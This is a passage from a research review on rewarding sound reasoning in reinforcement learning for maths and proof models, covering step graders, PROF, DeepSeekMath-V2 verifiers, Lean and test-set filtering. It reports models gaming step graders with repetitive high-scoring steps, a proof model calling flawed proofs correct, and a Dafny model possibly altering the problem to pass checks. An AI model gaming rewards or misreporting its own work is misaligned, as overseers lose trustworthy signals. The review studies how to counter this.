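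Another approach is to keep the answer-only reward but choose which solutions the model learns from. In Ye and colleagues' version, PROF, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and a step grader scores each one. PROF keeps eight of them, balancing right and wrong answers as evenly as possible. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores.

Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26% of the model's correct answers before reinforcement learning. Dropping the half of the correct answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the step grader was only moderately better than chance. These figures imply that about 18% of the remaining correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

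Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of the correct answers from the model trained with ordinary GRPO and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. Both rates are far below the 26% found before training. This suggests that answer-only training removed most of the flawed reasoning by itself, as Wen and colleagues' theorem would predict, and that the filter removed a little more. But the before and after rates come from separate audits, so they are not strictly comparable, and a two-point gap is small when the judge is an AI.

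PROF also improved accuracy slightly. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, using the better of two versions of the filter for each model.

| Starting model | Answer-only reward | Step scores added to the reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

PROF needs extra compute because it generates and scores solutions that it then discards. Ye and colleagues report that it still did better than GRPO when both had the same compute budget.

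### Gaming the step grader

Adding step scores directly to the reward made all three models less accurate than training with the answer check alone. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that the grader scored highly. Ye and colleagues explain that as the model changes, its solutions become unfamiliar to a grader trained in advance, which is then more likely to misjudge them. PROF is less vulnerable because it uses the step scores only to choose which solutions to keep, so a model can't earn a reward from them directly.

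*VeriGate* (2026) reports a similar failure on difficult problems. When the reward was the step score alone, the score rose quickly but the answers hardly improved. Ordinary GRPO hardly improved the answers either, because the problems were so hard, but it did not give the impression of progress. *VeriGate* proposes using the step grader only when the answer check gives all of a model's attempts the same score.

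Fluent solutions that go wrong in one place easily mislead step graders. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The rest of its solution was orderly, so the grader gave it 0.736 out of 1.

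To fix this, they subtract the average step score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. The average in this case was 0.643, so the solution's bonus shrinks from 0.736 to 0.093. Wrong attempts then get no bonus on average, but training can still favour the better ones. A small Qwen model trained this way answered 74.9% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 69.7% for a version trained with answer-only rewards and twice as many attempts per problem.

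The method also gives a signal when every attempt reaches the correct answer, which is when flawed reasoning survived in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Step scores could still favour the attempts with sound reasoning. But Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only answer accuracy, so they did not show that this happens.

Any grader may also penalise a valid method that it doesn't recognise. The model that found six consecutive primes by taking a sixth root could lose marks if the grader checked for a standard factorisation. Mang and colleagues accept that their grader, which stays fixed during training, may undervalue new but valid reasoning. Ye and colleagues warn that PROF may filter out unusual solutions. Grading the working can also make it less informative, because a model trained to write working that scores well may stop writing what it actually does.

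### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A grader can itself reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that choose the better of two responses. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred response B for four reasons, including that response A left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B had emojis and a heading that said "Under 100 Characters". It gave none of the experts' reasons, while the larger o3 gave three.

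Wang and colleagues define rationale consistency as the average share of human reasons that a judge also gives. They trained judges with GRPO using two rewards. One depended only on whether the judge chose the response that people preferred. The other multiplied this by a score for giving the same reasons as people, so a judge had to do both to get a high reward.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
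|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

Judges trained with either reward chose the preferred response about equally often on the training data, but those also rewarded for giving good reasons did better on new tests. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the judge rewarded for both averaged 82.9% on two tests, compared with 76.8% for the verdict-only judge. Wang and colleagues then used their judges to train another model, which wrote better when trained with the judge that gave better reasons.

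This is some of the clearest evidence that an answer-only reward can make reasoning worse, because the researchers measured the reasoning before and after training and changed only the reward. But matching human reasons isn't quite the same as reasoning well, because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason that the experts didn't mention. On creative writing, the reward for reasons raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, while the verdict-only reward lowered it to 0.17.

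The result may also not apply to mathematics. A judge that picks one of two responses at random is right about half the time, so beta, the success rate of flawed reasoning, is high, whereas a random guess at a mathematical answer is usually wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 but common when models compared pairs of responses. Audits of harder mathematics problems have found many more such answers, so having many possible answers doesn't always stop flawed reasoning from reaching the right one.

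Rewarding the reasons alone didn't work either. Wang and colleagues found that a judge trained this way gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

### Grading whole proofs

The same difficulty arose when Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts had graded example proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model, called a verifier, earned more reward the closer its grade was to theirs. This was an answer-only reward, with the grade as the answer, so when grading a flawed proof the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right grade and citing a fault that wasn't there.

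The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this second model's score. The average quality of the verifier's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. The second model also measured this quality, so part of the rise could reflect the verifier learning what that model scores highly.

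DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first this model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers had it grade its own proof and gave it this reward:

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it accurately describes the proof's flaws, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix as many mistakes as possible before submitting the proof.

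The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and improved the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

The results show that a model can learn to write rigorous proofs from another model's grades. They don't show how much the reward contributed compared with all this searching and checking, because DeepSeek had no matching model trained only on answers. People graded the first training examples, but automatic checks replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training. This saves money, but a mistake that all the AI graders miss can go uncorrected.

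*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later verifier trained with a similar check on its comments. The verifier examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it never finds a fault. If the checks are independent, a verifier that misses a certain mistake half the time would miss it all eight times in only 0.4% of cases. But a verifier that wrongly rejects a sound proof in 5% of checks would reject it 34% of the time under this rule. On a separate test set, the paper's verifier scored substantially higher than GPT-5.5.

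### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proof removes the need for a grader's judgement. In a language such as Lean, the model writes both the statement and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Because the proof is the answer, checking the answer also checks the reasoning, and an answer-only reward is nearly equivalent to a process reward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3 wrote their 2026 olympiad proofs this way, and Lean accepted them.

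Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who states a problem about debts in natural numbers could get a valid proof of the wrong claim. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

Formal checking guarantees that the written derivation is sound, but it doesn't show how the model found its answer. A model could use the "make it negative" rule to get -3 for (-8) - (-5), then have Lean confirm the result by calculation. Lean would accept the proof because the statement is true, even though the proof doesn't include the rule the model used.

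A model may also earn rewards by changing what it has to prove. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tests whether a program meets a written specification. The reward rose quickly, but the paper doesn't treat this as proof that the model had become better at verification, because the reward could also rise if the model made fewer syntax errors or altered the problem in a way that got past the safeguards.

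### Changing the questions instead

An easier remedy is to keep the answer-only reward and change the training set, either by removing questions that a wrong rule happens to answer correctly or by adding questions that it gets wrong. This can also catch flaws that a step grader can't detect, such as a habit of borrowing from the leftmost digit, which is the correct step in two-column subtractions.

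Developers already remove or rewrite some questions that are easy to guess. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes dropping a problem if small models get it right in any of eight attempts without reasoning first. *UloRL* (2025) turns multiple-choice and true-or-false questions into questions with short written answers, so that a model can't simply guess. *FEVO* (2025) does the same with multiple-choice questions about finance.

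These filters target guessing rather than particular wrong rules. A small model can probably answer both (-8) - (-5) and (-5) - (-8) without reasoning, so the first kind of filter would remove the item that exposes a wrong rule along with the one where that rule happens to give the right answer. Rewriting a multiple-choice question as an open one doesn't help if a wrong rule still gives the right answer. All three papers describe the filters as data preparation, not as an experiment on whether filtering makes reasoning sounder.

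The always-A and CoinRun experiments provide better evidence that changing the questions works, but the researchers in those experiments knew which shortcut to remove. No published trial seems to have taken a mathematics training set, removed the questions where a naturally occurring wrong rule happens to give the right answer, and then measured the reasoning.

In the closest experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write computer programs for 250 tasks. One group earned a reward when a program passed the original tests, about three per task. The other group earned a reward when a program passed a different set of tests, about 105 per task. A program is a written procedure and each test is a question for it, so a test that a faulty program passes is a coincidence item for that program. The larger set is much more likely to include a discriminating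 item, which is a test that the faulty program fails.

Zhang published the main predictions and analysis methods before collecting the data. After 400 training steps on five random seeds, the models trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks than those trained with the original tests. The true advantage was unlikely to be more than 0.75 points. Yet many faulty programs had been rewarded under the original tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 48% were wrong. In the other cases, the stricter tests were faulty or the program was not clearly wrong.

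The share of rewarded programs that were faulty did not grow during training, and the models had already made the same mistakes before it. The weak tests therefore seem to have preserved these mistakes without making them more common. One likely reason is that the mistakes varied so much. In the largest group of wrong programs, all 55 were different, so no single bad habit earned rewards across many tasks. A wrong rule that works on hundreds of similar questions could become more common during training.

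The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained briefly, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training. But a developer can find the weak questions with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts closely predicted which tasks would reward faulty programs during training. A developer could do something similar in mathematics by having an untrained model solve each problem several times, then changing the numbers and checking whether the methods that gave the right answer still work.
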